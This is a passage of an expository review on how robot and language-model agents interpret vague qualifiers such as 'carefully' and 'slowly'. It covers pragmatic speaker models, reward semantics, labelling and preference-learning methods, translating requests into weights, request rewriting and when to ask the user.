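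The wording evidently contains information that the choice does not, but little about how much each feature matters to the user. Even users who tried to describe all of their preferences left the trade-offs unclear. One wrote "i prefer delta if affordable" without saying how much more she would pay for a Delta flight. Users also tended to repeat their strongest preferences from round to round, while each new choice gave information about every feature. An agent that has to estimate how much someone would pay to save an hour may learn more from a few past bookings than from another sentence.

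Words such as "carefully" also leave undecided how long a request applies. If a user says "careful with those glasses" on Monday, the agent has to decide whether to slow down with the same glasses on Thursday. Sumers and colleagues distinguish between instructions, which tell an agent what to do now, and descriptions, which tell it what is good or bad in general. "Hold that one by the stem" is an instruction, and "those glasses break easily" is a description. "Careful with those glasses" could be either.

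Their model predicts whether a helpful speaker will choose an instruction or a description. If the agent will make H decisions, an utterance is worth (1/H) × its value for the present decision + (1 − 1/H) × its average value for later ones. Suppose an instruction is worth 2 now and nothing later, and a description is worth 1 both now and later. The instruction is then worth 2/H overall and the description 1, so the speaker should give the instruction for a single decision and the description for three or more.

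In an experiment, 99 people played guides who advised tourists on which mushrooms to pick. They mostly gave instructions to tourists who would visit only one patch, and descriptions to those who would go on to others. An agent can therefore take an instruction as a sign that the speaker was thinking only of the present. A model that made this inference earned an average reward of 0.94 in future patches, compared with 0.79 for one that took the guides literally. Words about manner, such as "carefully", may offer fewer clues, because the experiment used a menu that cleanly separated instructions from descriptions.

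### When the agent is wrong about the speaker

All these inferences depend on assumptions about how the speaker chooses words. If a user never says anything stronger than "carefully", however much care she wants, the agent learns nothing from the word, and the probability that she wants ordinary care stays at 50 per cent. An agent that assumes she would have used a stronger phrase puts it at 75 per cent, and will be too rough with her glasses more often than a literal-minded agent would expect.

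Silence can mislead an agent even more. Suppose half of all users care about their cups, users who don't care never say "carefully", and the agent assumes that those who do care say it 90 per cent of the time. When a user says only "carry the cup to the table", the agent puts the chance that she cares at 0.1/1.1, or about 9 per cent. If people who care say it only 30 per cent of the time, the chance is really 0.7/1.7, or about 41 per cent, so the agent is too willing to hurry.

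Milli and Dragan (2019) ask in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* whether it is safer for a robot to assume that people are teaching it or just acting. In their example, a robot watches someone choose a route to learn whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a person who is teaching will cross it to show this, but a person who is just walking may still take the pavement. A robot that assumes the person is teaching may therefore wrongly conclude that grass is forbidden when the person just happened to stay on the pavement.

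"Literal or Pedagogic Human?" proves that a literal robot with a teaching human does at least as well as a teaching-minded robot with a literal human, in any game where the human and robot share the same payoff. The proof needs only that the robot responds as well as possible to the human it expects, and that a human who starts teaching does no worse with the literal robot than before. The literal robot therefore has the better worst case, but it may not do better on average, because the theorem doesn't compare how much each robot loses when it is wrong about the human. If nearly everyone is teaching, the teaching-minded robot could still be the better choice.

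Milli and Dragan's data supports the literal robot more strongly than the theorem does. Using demonstrations from sixty people in an earlier experiment, they found that even when people were trying to teach, the literal robot did slightly better than the robot that assumes they are teaching, although the difference wasn't significant. They suspect that people vary in how much they teach, which hurts the robot that relies on it. They also found that a model that predicts people's behaviour more accurately doesn't necessarily help the robot infer their goals.

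The mushroom experiment seems to conflict with this, because every pragmatic model beat the literal one there. However, a literal reader learns nothing from an instruction to pick a particular mushroom when that mushroom is absent from a patch, so there was much to gain by reading more into it, and most of the gain came from instructions. A literal robot already learns a good deal from walking demonstrations. Sumers and colleagues also found that wrong assumptions reduced performance. Models that assumed a fixed number of future decisions earned 0.83 and 0.91, less than the model that estimated the number from the utterance. "Carefully" is probably closer to the mushroom case, because its literal meaning settles so little.

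Speakers may also differ in honesty. A user who cares only about results might call her tumblers priceless to make the robot slow down. The speaker model in the mushroom study predicts such exaggeration, but participants regularly chose a true description over a false one that would have earned the tourist more. An agent that discounts strong words to allow for exaggeration would therefore underrate warnings from people like these participants.

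An agent can understand how speakers choose their words and still be wrong about how often they want extreme care. In the example with two phrases, the agent started by assuming that users want extreme care half the time. Suppose it now works in a museum, where people want extreme care nine times out of ten. The speakers choose their words as before, but after "carefully" the probability of ordinary care is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × ⅓) = 25 per cent. An agent that keeps its original assumption will still put it at 75 per cent.

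Speed raises the same problem. TempoBridge in effect defines "slow" as 0.7 times the speed the policy would otherwise have chosen, so the demonstrations determine what counts as normal. A robot that usually carries things at 50 centimetres per second would slow to 35, which may still be alarming on a hospital ward where nurses carry trays at 20. Listeners may also differ in what they consider normal. According to the encyclopedia, a 16-year-old and a 50-year-old apply "old" to different people, and someone's own height influences whom they call tall. A frail user and an athletic one might reasonably disagree about whether the same robot is moving slowly.

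### Does language add ambiguity or only move it?

A picture of a cup on a table specifies the cup's target position more exactly than most sentences could, but it leaves the route and pace to defaults such as the discount factor. An engineer usually chose those defaults without knowing about the cup. When the user adds "carefully", she gives the agent some evidence about how to move the cup, which was already uncertain and which the agent would otherwise settle by default.

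Vague words still provide evidence. According to the encyclopedia, learning that someone is tall doesn't rule out any particular height, but it makes greater heights more likely. Similarly, "carefully" doesn't fix a speed, but it makes it less likely that the user wants a violent swing of the arm.

Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that reward functions need interpretation too, even though they consist of numbers. They borrow a distinction from linguistics between syntax, the form of an expression, and semantics, its meaning, and treat a reward as part of a goal's syntax. A reward of 7 means nothing on its own. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves an agent's preferences unchanged, so 7 in one function can mean the same as 70 in another. On their account, the meaning lies in how the rewards rank behaviours.

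That ranking depends on a rule for combining the rewards. Abel and Ho use the sequence 2, −1, 0, 4 as an example. If the rule is to add the rewards, this sequence totals 5 and is worse than 0, 0, 0, 6, which totals 6. With a discount factor of 0.5, the first sequence is worth 2 and the second 0.75, so the first is better. Someone who gives only the rewards therefore hasn't yet said which sequence she prefers.

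Even with the rule settled, a small addition can change a reward's meaning in ways its author didn't intend. Abel and Ho describe a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and adds a reward for each day she improves on the day before. Unless she also penalises getting slower, the best plan is to keep improving and slipping back for ever. To address mistakes of this kind, *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) has the agent treat a written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, much as a listener treats a remark, and explicitly compares the designer to a speaker. Engineers who choose rewards to avoid pragmatics may therefore still need it.

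We can't calculate whether a run was careful in the way we can calculate its reward. Once engineers specify that rewards add up with a discount factor of 0.99, anyone can calculate which of two runs scores higher, even if the higher-scoring run isn't the one the engineers wanted. A target is easier still to check, since the cup is either on the table or not.

Measurement can't always settle whether a vague word applies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of whether cutting one head off a two-headed man counts as decapitating him. Better information would settle most borderline questions, but not this one. Similarly, a camera can establish that a robot moved at 22 centimetres per second, but not whether that counts as slow. Some philosophers hold that such words have exact boundaries that nobody can know. That view is controversial, and an engineer couldn't use an unknowable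 boundary to mark a test.

A misreading of a word such as "carefully" can go unnoticed or look like success. Benchmarks that include "carefully" differ on whether the word should change a robot's behaviour. If a user asks for a text that is harder to read and the model also makes it more formal, a researcher may record the formality as a side effect, even though the user would see it as a natural part of her request. Misreading a qualifier can also be worse than not receiving one. A robot that takes "carefully cross the road" to mean "slowly" has complied by its own standard, but it spends longer in front of the traffic than a robot told only to cross.

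On balance, a qualifier such as "carefully" shifts ambiguity about how to do a task more than it adds to it, because the agent has to interpret the word instead of following defaults that an engineer chose. This gives the user some influence over the result but makes errors harder to see. Some errors are still obvious, because vague words have clear cases as well as borderline ones. For example, a robot that drops a glass into the cupboard from a height has not been careful by anyone's standard.

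For words with a single dimension, comparisons can be clear even in borderline cases. People who disagree about whether a robot moved slowly can still agree that it moved more slowly than before. Kennedy cautions that comparatives may be less clear for words with several dimensions, such as "clever" and "good". If a robot carries a glass more slowly but passes closer to the edge of the table, two observers can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether it was more careful.

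## What makes agents honour qualifiers better?

The robot policy π0.5 could complete its tasks quickly or slowly, but it hardly changed pace when told to go "slowly". To fix this, a developer can add descriptions of how each recorded movement was made to the training data, or have people judge the robot's runs on one quality at a time. The developer can also use a separate program to turn the user's words into numbers that the policy responds to, or have the request revised before the agent acts on it. The choice of remedy also determines who decides what "carefully" means, which is often someone other than the user.

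### Labels that describe how

Adding descriptions to existing recordings costs far less than making new ones. In *How to Instruct Your Robot*, Kim and colleagues estimate that using a vision-language model to write one kind of description for a million clips would cost about $1,100.

In *FineVLA*, Hu, Huang and colleagues ran the larger test of how such descriptions affect obedience. They chose 47,159 representative recordings from the 972,247 in ten public datasets. A vision-language model drafted a step-by-step description of each recording from its video frames, and people checked the drafts against the videos. The average label grew from 9.3 words to 96.8. The descriptions follow ten headings, including the arm that moves, where the gripper touches the object, the direction of approach, the path and rotation, and what the robot does after a failed grasp.

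They then trained policies on different mixtures of short and detailed labels and tested them on a real two-armed robot. The tests came in pairs that used almost the same scene and changed only one detail of the instruction, such as "from above" or "from the right side". The robot attempted each variant ten times and earned marks out of 100 for the steps it completed.

| Detail that changed | Short labels only | Half short, half detailed | Detailed labels only |
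|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the object | 22 | 40 | 25 |
| Pose of the object | 24 | 47 | 41 |
| Direction of approach | 60 | 78 | 70 |
| Direction of rotation | 76 | 86 | 80 |
| Which arm to use | 60 | 64 | 60 |

Across these tasks and two general ones, the average mark was 49.9 with short labels, 62.7 with the even mixture and 54.4 with detailed labels alone. These marks mix success with compliance, because a robot can complete several steps while ignoring the detail. The share of instruction violations is a better guide to compliance, and it fell from 34 per cent with short labels to 12 per cent with the even mixture.

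The mixture of short and detailed labels probably works best because users speak in short sentences. Hu and colleagues suggest that the policy learns what to achieve from short labels, and that a policy trained only on descriptions of nearly a hundred words gets little practice with ordinary commands. The mixture also did better in simulation, where success on the easier set of tasks rose from 71.8 to 86.8 per cent with an even mixture but only to 78.3 per cent with detailed labels alone.

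Better wording may not explain the whole gain. In the larger of the two training collections, the detailed labels cover 5,872 selected recordings and the short ones cover 84,067, so changing the mixture can also change which recordings the policy is trained on most often. The benefit hardly extended to new combinations. When the instruction paired the left hand with the right bowl, which no training example did, the score rose only from 0 to 10.

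For a word like "slowly", the more serious problem is that none of the ten headings covers speed, force or care. The selection step makes this worse. Hu and colleagues grouped recordings of the same task by dynamic time warping, which largely disregards speed, and kept representatives of each group, because near-duplicates often differ only in speed or in small shifts of position. This is a sensible use of a limited labelling budget, but it can discard the recordings of one task at different speeds that a robot needs to learn "slowly".

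Kim and colleagues compared four kinds of description, covering the arm's motion, the scene, the arm's posture, and the reason for each step. No kind was best on all 17 simulated kitchen tasks. Descriptions of motion raised success at sliding a dishwasher rack from 38 to 75 per cent, but raised average success across all the tasks only from 44 to 46 per cent.

One of their observations suggests why richer labels might make a policy respond more to language in general. They traced attention in the part of the network that generates actions while the robot closed a toaster oven. In the policy trained on short labels, attention went almost entirely to a marker at the start of the text, while in the policy trained on descriptions of motion, it spread to words such as "push" and "inward". This is a single example, and attention to a word doesn't prove that the word changes the movement. But it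 fits the earlier finding that short labels give a policy little reason to use the instruction.

These descriptions would also miss speed, because the model that wrote them received at most ten evenly spaced frames from each clip. If one arm lifts a cup in four seconds and another takes eight along the same path, the two sets of frames look alike. A developer can label speed without a vision model, since the robot's log records it at every moment, and π0.7's training data already include speed labels.

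A log doesn't directly show whether an agent acted carefully, so whoever labels the recordings has to decide which ones count as careful, and that decision applies to every later user. The FineVLA approach avoids this judgement by naming physical details instead. A robot trained this way can follow "approach from the right side", but "carefully" doesn't specify which side to approach from.

### Judging one quality at a time

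People often find it easier to say which of two runs was more careful than to say whether a single run was careful. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues built a training method on such comparisons in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026).

Earlier methods usually asked people which of two runs was better overall, a question that sometimes has no good answer. In one task, a robot has to move toast from a tray to a plate. One run might use the gripper's fingers, which is unhygienic, while another uses the spatula correctly but drops the toast. Two annotators who agree about everything they saw can still choose differently because they weigh hygiene against success differently, and their disagreement adds noise to the training data.

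Torne and colleagues let annotators judge each quality, which they call an axis, separately. An annotator watches two complete runs side by side and, for each axis, such as speed, smoothness or hygiene, picks the better run or marks the two as equal. In the toast task, the annotators named the axes themselves.

A reward model learns from these choices. It takes a run τ and the name of an axis l, and returns a score r(τ | l). The predicted probability that people prefer run 1 to run 2 on that axis is

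1/(1 + e^−(r(τ₁ | l) − r(τ₂ | l))).

Suppose the two runs score 1.5 and 0.5 for "speed". The model predicts that people will call the first one faster 73 per cent of the time. If the same runs score 0.2 and 1.2 for "carefulness", it predicts that people will call the first one more careful only 27 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions match the annotators' choices as closely as possible. In the experiments with real robots, the reward model is a vision-language model that takes the axis name as text, so it can learn that "fast" and "speed" mean nearly the same thing.

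The policy then has to learn what the scores mean for its movements. The reward model scores every recorded run on each chosen axis, and the researchers rescale the scores so that 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. They add these numbers to the instruction after the task name and train π0.5 to imitate the run. Poor runs stay in the training set with their low scores, so the policy can connect high speed scores with fast motion and low ones with slow motion, which it could not do with the usual labels. At test time, the user writes the scores that the robot should aim for.

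The cycle can repeat, with people comparing the new policy's runs before training starts again. When the robot was learning to fold shorts, people mostly compared whether each fold happened at all. Once it folded reliably, they focused on wrinkles and alignment.

The method succeeded in an average of 75 per cent of runs across four tasks on a real robot arm. The next best method, which imitated the demonstrations and any successful runs, succeeded in 37 per cent.

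| Task | Separate axes (%) | Best other method on that task (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Set a table | 94 | 77 |
| Put toast on a plate | 70 | 30 |
| Fold shorts | 55 | 30 |
| Put a cube in the named bowl | 81 | 43 |

Each figure is based on only 20 runs, so individual rows are uncertain, but the advantage appears in all four. Having more labels doesn't explain the advantage. Torne and colleagues collected far more overall judgements, giving the older method about as many labels on three of the tasks, and its average was still 34 per cent. In one simulated task, where a robot had to put two objects into containers in the right order, overall judgements did almost as well (79 per cent against 84, within the margin of error).

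These figures mostly measure success. Only the cube task required one policy to follow different requests on a real robot. Those requests specified which of three bowls to use, and a target state could have done that just as well.

The best evidence about qualifiers of manner, such as speed, comes from a simulated robot that puts a nut on one of two pegs. The demonstrations for the left peg included fast and slow runs, but those for the right peg were all slow. When the researchers set the scores to request the right peg and high speed, the robot succeeded every time and took 253 steps on average, compared with 348 for plain imitation and about 390 for policies trained on overall judgements. It was faster on the right peg than any demonstration for that peg, so it had combined the speed of the fast left-peg runs with the destination of the right-peg ones.

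The networks tested on gSCAN mostly failed at this kind of combination when they had to pull something while spinning. The peg experiment was easier in some ways, because it had only two axes, one task and no language. Its reward model had a separate output for each axis, and the policy received the scores as plain numbers. We can't tell from this experiment whether a robot that has learned fast and slow folding from written scores could also wipe slowly.

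Separate judgements reduce one ambiguity but leave others. The toast annotators used 41 different labels to compare 295 pairs of runs, but the policy took only five axes: speed, smoothness, damage to the toast, hygiene and plating quality. A person or program had to decide which labels were synonyms. If an annotator wrote "careful", that label could have been grouped with smoothness or with damage, and a user who later asks for more care gets whichever the developer chose.

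A quality can also improve during training without becoming something the user can adjust. Methods that learned only from success put the plates in the right places but often dropped them. People judged the new method's table-setting runs for carefulness, among other things. But the example prompt that Torne and colleagues give for this task has scores only for the placement of four items and the formality of the setting, so a host who wanted extra care with one set of plates would have no score to raise.

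Even when the right axis exists, the user has to choose a score, which Torne and colleagues list as a limitation of the method. A request for 2.0 on both speed and smoothness may describe a run unlike any in the data. The policy might manage it, as it did with the right peg, or it might move unpredictably.

A score also specifies a level, not a rate of exchange. This lets a user request a middling level of both speed and safety even when no linear weight would select that option. But if the robot can't reach both levels at once, the two scores don't specify which to give up, just as "in the kitchen within four minutes" didn't specify what to do when a door was closed.

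The list of axes is fixed once training ends. A user who wants the robot to work quietly because a baby is asleep can't add an axis for noise without new comparisons and more training. Collecting the comparisons also takes considerable work, at 239 to 325 pairs of videos per real-world task, although one viewing yields several labels, which roughly halved the collection time per label.

### Turning words into numbers

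Few people would choose to type 0.9 for distance and 0.3 for speed. In *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) let people speak normally and had language models choose the numbers.

Suppose a shopper asks a robot in a supermarket to keep clear of her. A vision-language model first describes the scene from the robot's camera, including the room type, the lighting, the objects and whether people are present. A language model then turns her request into a written rule, such as keeping a large distance from people in a supermarket, and stores it with an explanation. Finally, another language model uses the scene description and the relevant rules to set four weights between 0 and 1, for a short route, distance from obstacles, distance from people, and speed.

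The policy that drives the robot was trained by reinforcement learning with a reward of the form λ₁r₁ + λ₂r₂ + λ₃r₃ + λ₄r₄, plus fixed requirements to reach the goal and avoid collisions. It takes the weights λ as an input and never receives the shopper's words. One trained policy can therefore cover many trade-offs, and the driving changes as soon as the weights do.

The researchers tried this on a Toyota service robot in three places, with five runs for each condition. The table gives the averages.

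| Place and request | Speed (m/s) | Distance from people (m) | Path length (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, no request | 0.23 | 1.01 | 2.82 |
| Office, keep away from people | 0.17 | 1.25 | 2.66 |
| Office, go slowly near people | 0.09 | 1.07 | 2.83 |
| Home, no request | 0.24 | 1.42 | 3.26 |
| Home, keep away from people | 0.09 | 2.01 | 3.88 |
| Home, take an efficient route | 0.09 | 1.94 | 2.96 |
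| Supermarket, no request | 0.20 | 0.94 | 2.31 |
| Supermarket, keep away from people | 0.12 | 1.23 | 3.28 |

In every case the requested quantity moved in the right direction, sometimes by a large amount. When asked to go slowly near people, the office robot cut its speed by more than half, while its path and its distance from people hardly changed. It followed "slowly" much more clearly than π0.5 did. In a further test, the robot was asked to keep its distance from fragile glass bottles in the supermarket. Its average distance from them rose from 0.94 to 1.06 metres, and the aisles left little room for more.

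Asking for distance from people also slowed the robot in all three places. At home, the estimated trip time (path length divided by speed) rose from about 14 seconds to about 43. Someone who feels crowded by a robot may be glad that it slows down, but she didn't ask for that, and the person waiting for the delivery may mind the delay.

When asked to be efficient, the robot took a path 9 per cent shorter but moved so slowly that the trip took about 33 seconds instead of 14. In this system, "efficient" means a short route, whereas most people who ask for an efficient trip want a quick one. The robot also stayed 1.94 metres from people, almost as far as when it had been told to keep away, so perhaps the weight on distance had remained high. Sethuraman and colleagues count this run as a success because they measured efficiency by path length.

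A wrong weight affects the robot's behaviour as much as a right one. To measure translation errors, the researchers wrote the correct weights for 27 scenes by hand and compared them with the weights that four language models produced. Mistral Large 2.1 was off by 0.10 on average and GPT-4o by 0.14. Gemini 2.0 Flash was off by 0.44 on average and by 0.81 on distance from people, which is close to the opposite of the request on a scale from 0 to 1. Even if the policy no longer ignores "keep away from people", the robot may still go near them because the language model has translated the request into a weight of 0.1.

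All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may translate better. The system also has to recognise the scene. The researchers' chosen vision model identified the type of room in 98.6 per cent of 70 test images but found only 53.6 per cent of the objects. A rule about glass bottles has no effect if the model misses the bottles. Sethuraman and colleagues also warn that if the model detects a person who isn't there, the robot could change its behaviour without cause.

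People can inspect the intermediate steps, which is an advantage over a policy that takes words directly. The rules are in plain language, so a user can correct one before the robot acts on it. In one study, 24 participants rated the rules as easy to interpret, with averages above 6 on a seven-point scale for both language models tested. But the robot didn't drive with the weights from that study, so the participants approved only the wording and explanations. They might have rejected the weights if they had seen the robot drive with them.

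Translation also takes time. On average, the system needed 9.6 seconds to describe the scene, 5.9 to update the rules and 3.3 to choose the weights. Meanwhile, the robot keeps driving with the old weights. If the three steps run one after another, a new request takes about 19 seconds to change how the robot drives, which is longer than the 12 or so seconds it took to cross the whole office. The delay doesn't matter for a standing preference, but it is too long for a person who shouts "slowly!" as the robot comes towards her.

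*Promptable Behaviors* (Hwang, Weihs and colleagues, 2024) had already steered one policy with weights inferred from people, but according to Sethuraman and colleagues, it used the same weights whatever the surroundings. The newer system's rules can require the robot to keep its distance in the kitchen but not in an empty corridor. TempoBridge is also a translator, but a simpler one that turns words about pace into a single multiplier.

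### What does a weight of 0.7 mean?

Language models can also take a list of weights. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, put the weights before the user's prompt, for example 0.7 for humour and 0.3 for helpfulness. They use reinforcement learning to train the model on eleven such pairs, from (0, 1) to (1, 0), so that its replies suit each pair.

The agents' training exposes an ambiguity that numbers were supposed to remove. A weight can reasonably be read as either a rate of exchange or a share of the total. For example, suppose a worker can gather ten logs or catch ten fish in an hour, and an employer gives wood a weight of 0.7 and fish 0.3. If the weights are rates of exchange, an hour of gathering wood is worth 7 and an hour of fishing is worth 3, so the worker should never fish. If the employer meant that about 70 per cent of the haul should be wood, the worker should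 fish for about three hours in ten.

He and colleagues lean towards the second reading. Their method rewards the weighted sum but also penalises the model when the average rewards stray too far from the numbers in the list. In a small simulated task about fishing and gathering wood, policies trained on the weighted sum alone tended to pursue one good and neglect the other, while the new method's single policy came close to the requested proportions for each pair of weights. Anyone who builds a translator from words to weights needs to know which reading the underlying model was trained for.

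In chat tests, whenever the weight on humour went up, the model's replies became more humorous relative to how helpful they were. On a measure of how closely the order of the model's behaviour matched the order of the weights, where 1 is perfect, the method scored 1.00 in both of its main tests. An earlier method that also used a single model scored 0.78 and 0.91. The model also handled weights between those used in training.

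A model that became only slightly funnier at each of the ten steps would also score 1.00, so a perfect score for order doesn't show that the amounts are right. Other models, not people, judged how funny or helpful the replies were, and the main tests used single replies rather than long tasks with tools. He and colleagues suggest adding a module that translates ordinary language into weights, but this would bring back the errors seen in the navigation system.

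Some commercial models already have a control of this kind, separate from the prompt, that sets how much the model reasons before it answers. Yamin and colleagues used it to run GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning. For someone who wants a quick, inexpensive answer, this setting is more dependable than the word "cheaply" because the model doesn't have to interpret it. But it affects only the cost of the model's own computation. A traveller who wants a cheap flight might do better with more reasoning, since the agent has to compare more fares.

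Using less reasoning can even weaken the agent's grasp of other trade-offs. In the medical experiments, GPT-5's implied weights moved the wrong way twice as often with minimal reasoning as with high reasoning. A budget display for searches and page views is similarly narrow, since it shows the agent how much it has left but not how much the user wants it to save.

### Rewording the request

If a policy follows some descriptions better than others, another program can rewrite the user's request before the policy receives it. Kim and colleagues trained a small language model, called the instructor, to do this. It takes the task and the first camera images and writes a description like those in the policy's training data. "Close the toaster oven door" might become a sentence about pushing the door inward and then pulling the arm away.

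The instructor raised average success on the kitchen tasks from 44 to 49 per cent. Choosing the best kind of description for each task with hindsight would have given 52 per cent, so the instructor achieved more than half of the possible gain. It took about 1.9 seconds to write a description, but the robot could start with the original instruction and switch when the description was ready. Success was 49.0 per cent this way and 49.5 per cent when the robot waited.

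Splitting a request into steps also helped. Kim and colleagues tested 18 longer tasks, such as fetching a mug, placing it under a coffee machine and pressing the start button. An ordinary policy completed 13 per cent of them when given the whole request at once and 19 per cent when given one familiar step at a time. For the policy trained on richer descriptions, the figures were 15 and 22 per cent. When the instructor wrote the step descriptions, the rate was only 18 per cent, so rewriting can also lower the success rate. The method relied on the simulator to report when each step was complete, which a real robot would have to work out from its cameras.

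These gains are all in success rate, and a rewriter trained to raise success may delete the qualifier. To train the instructor, the researchers measured how often the policy succeeded with each kind of description, then favoured the kinds that worked best on each task. This procedure doesn't reward the instructor for keeping "carefully". If it turns "carefully close the door" into a description of an ordinary push, the door closes more reliably, but the policy is no longer told to be careful. Developers who use such a rewriter should compare how often the agent honours the qualifier, as well as how often it succeeds, with and without the rewriter.

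A rewriter could instead be trained to spell the qualifier out. It might replace "carefully" with "hold the glass by the stem and approach from above", which a policy trained on FineVLA's labels might be able to follow. But the rewriter would be picking one reading of "carefully" for the user, who might have preferred another.

### Asking the user

The agent can instead ask which reading the user wants. Questions take up the user's time, so it helps to estimate how useful an answer would be.

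Without the middle route, the robot with the tray of glasses has two options. The fast route takes 2 minutes and breaks 0.30 glasses on average, and the slow route takes 5 minutes and breaks 0.02. Suppose the robot thinks a broken glass is equally likely to be as bad for the user as a 5-minute delay or a 15-minute one. If it doesn't ask, it has to use the average, 10 minutes. Counting breakages, the fast route is then equivalent to a delay of 2 + 0.30 × 10 = 5.0 minutes and the slow one to 5 + 0.02 × 10 = 5.2, so the robot takes the fast route.

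If the robot asks, it can match the route to the answer. With a weight of 5 it takes the fast route, for a weighted total of 3.5 minutes, and with a weight of 15 it takes the slow one, for 5.3. The average is 4.4 minutes, so the answer is worth 0.6 minutes, or 36 seconds. The robot should ask if the question would trouble the user less than a 36-second delay.

The value of asking depends heavily on how unsure the robot is. If it's already 90 per cent confident that the weight is 5, taking the fast route without asking has an expected loss of 3.8 minutes, compared with 3.68 if it asks first. Asking saves about 7 seconds, which hardly justifies interrupting a host mid-conversation. But if the robot has twenty trays to carry and the same answer applies to all of them, one question saves more than two minutes.

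The robot's question also matters, because a user who is asked "How careful should I be?" is likely to answer with another vague word. The robot would do better to describe the two routes and let her choose between three broken glasses in ten trips and an extra three minutes per trip. Her choice shows whether her weight is above or below 10.7, which is all the robot needs to know to pick a route.

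A question like this can mislead the user if its estimates are wrong, and language-model agents tend to underestimate the resources a task will take. Suppose the robot tells her that the slow route takes 3 minutes when it really takes 5. If her weight is 5, the slow route's weighted total appears to be 3.1 minutes and the fast route's 3.5, so she chooses the slow one. Its true total is 5.1 minutes, so the robot would have done better to take the fast route without asking.

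Agents do well to ask a question when requests conflict, because that is when they are most uncertain. If a user told the robot last week to keep well away from her and today tells it to hurry through a narrow hall, the new request might cancel the old rule or be a one-time exception. In the navigation system, a language model resolves such conflicts by itself, but Sethuraman and colleagues think it should consult the user instead.

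A user's answer helps only if the agent can act on it. π0.5, for example, would hardly slow down even if its user said the slow trip was fine.
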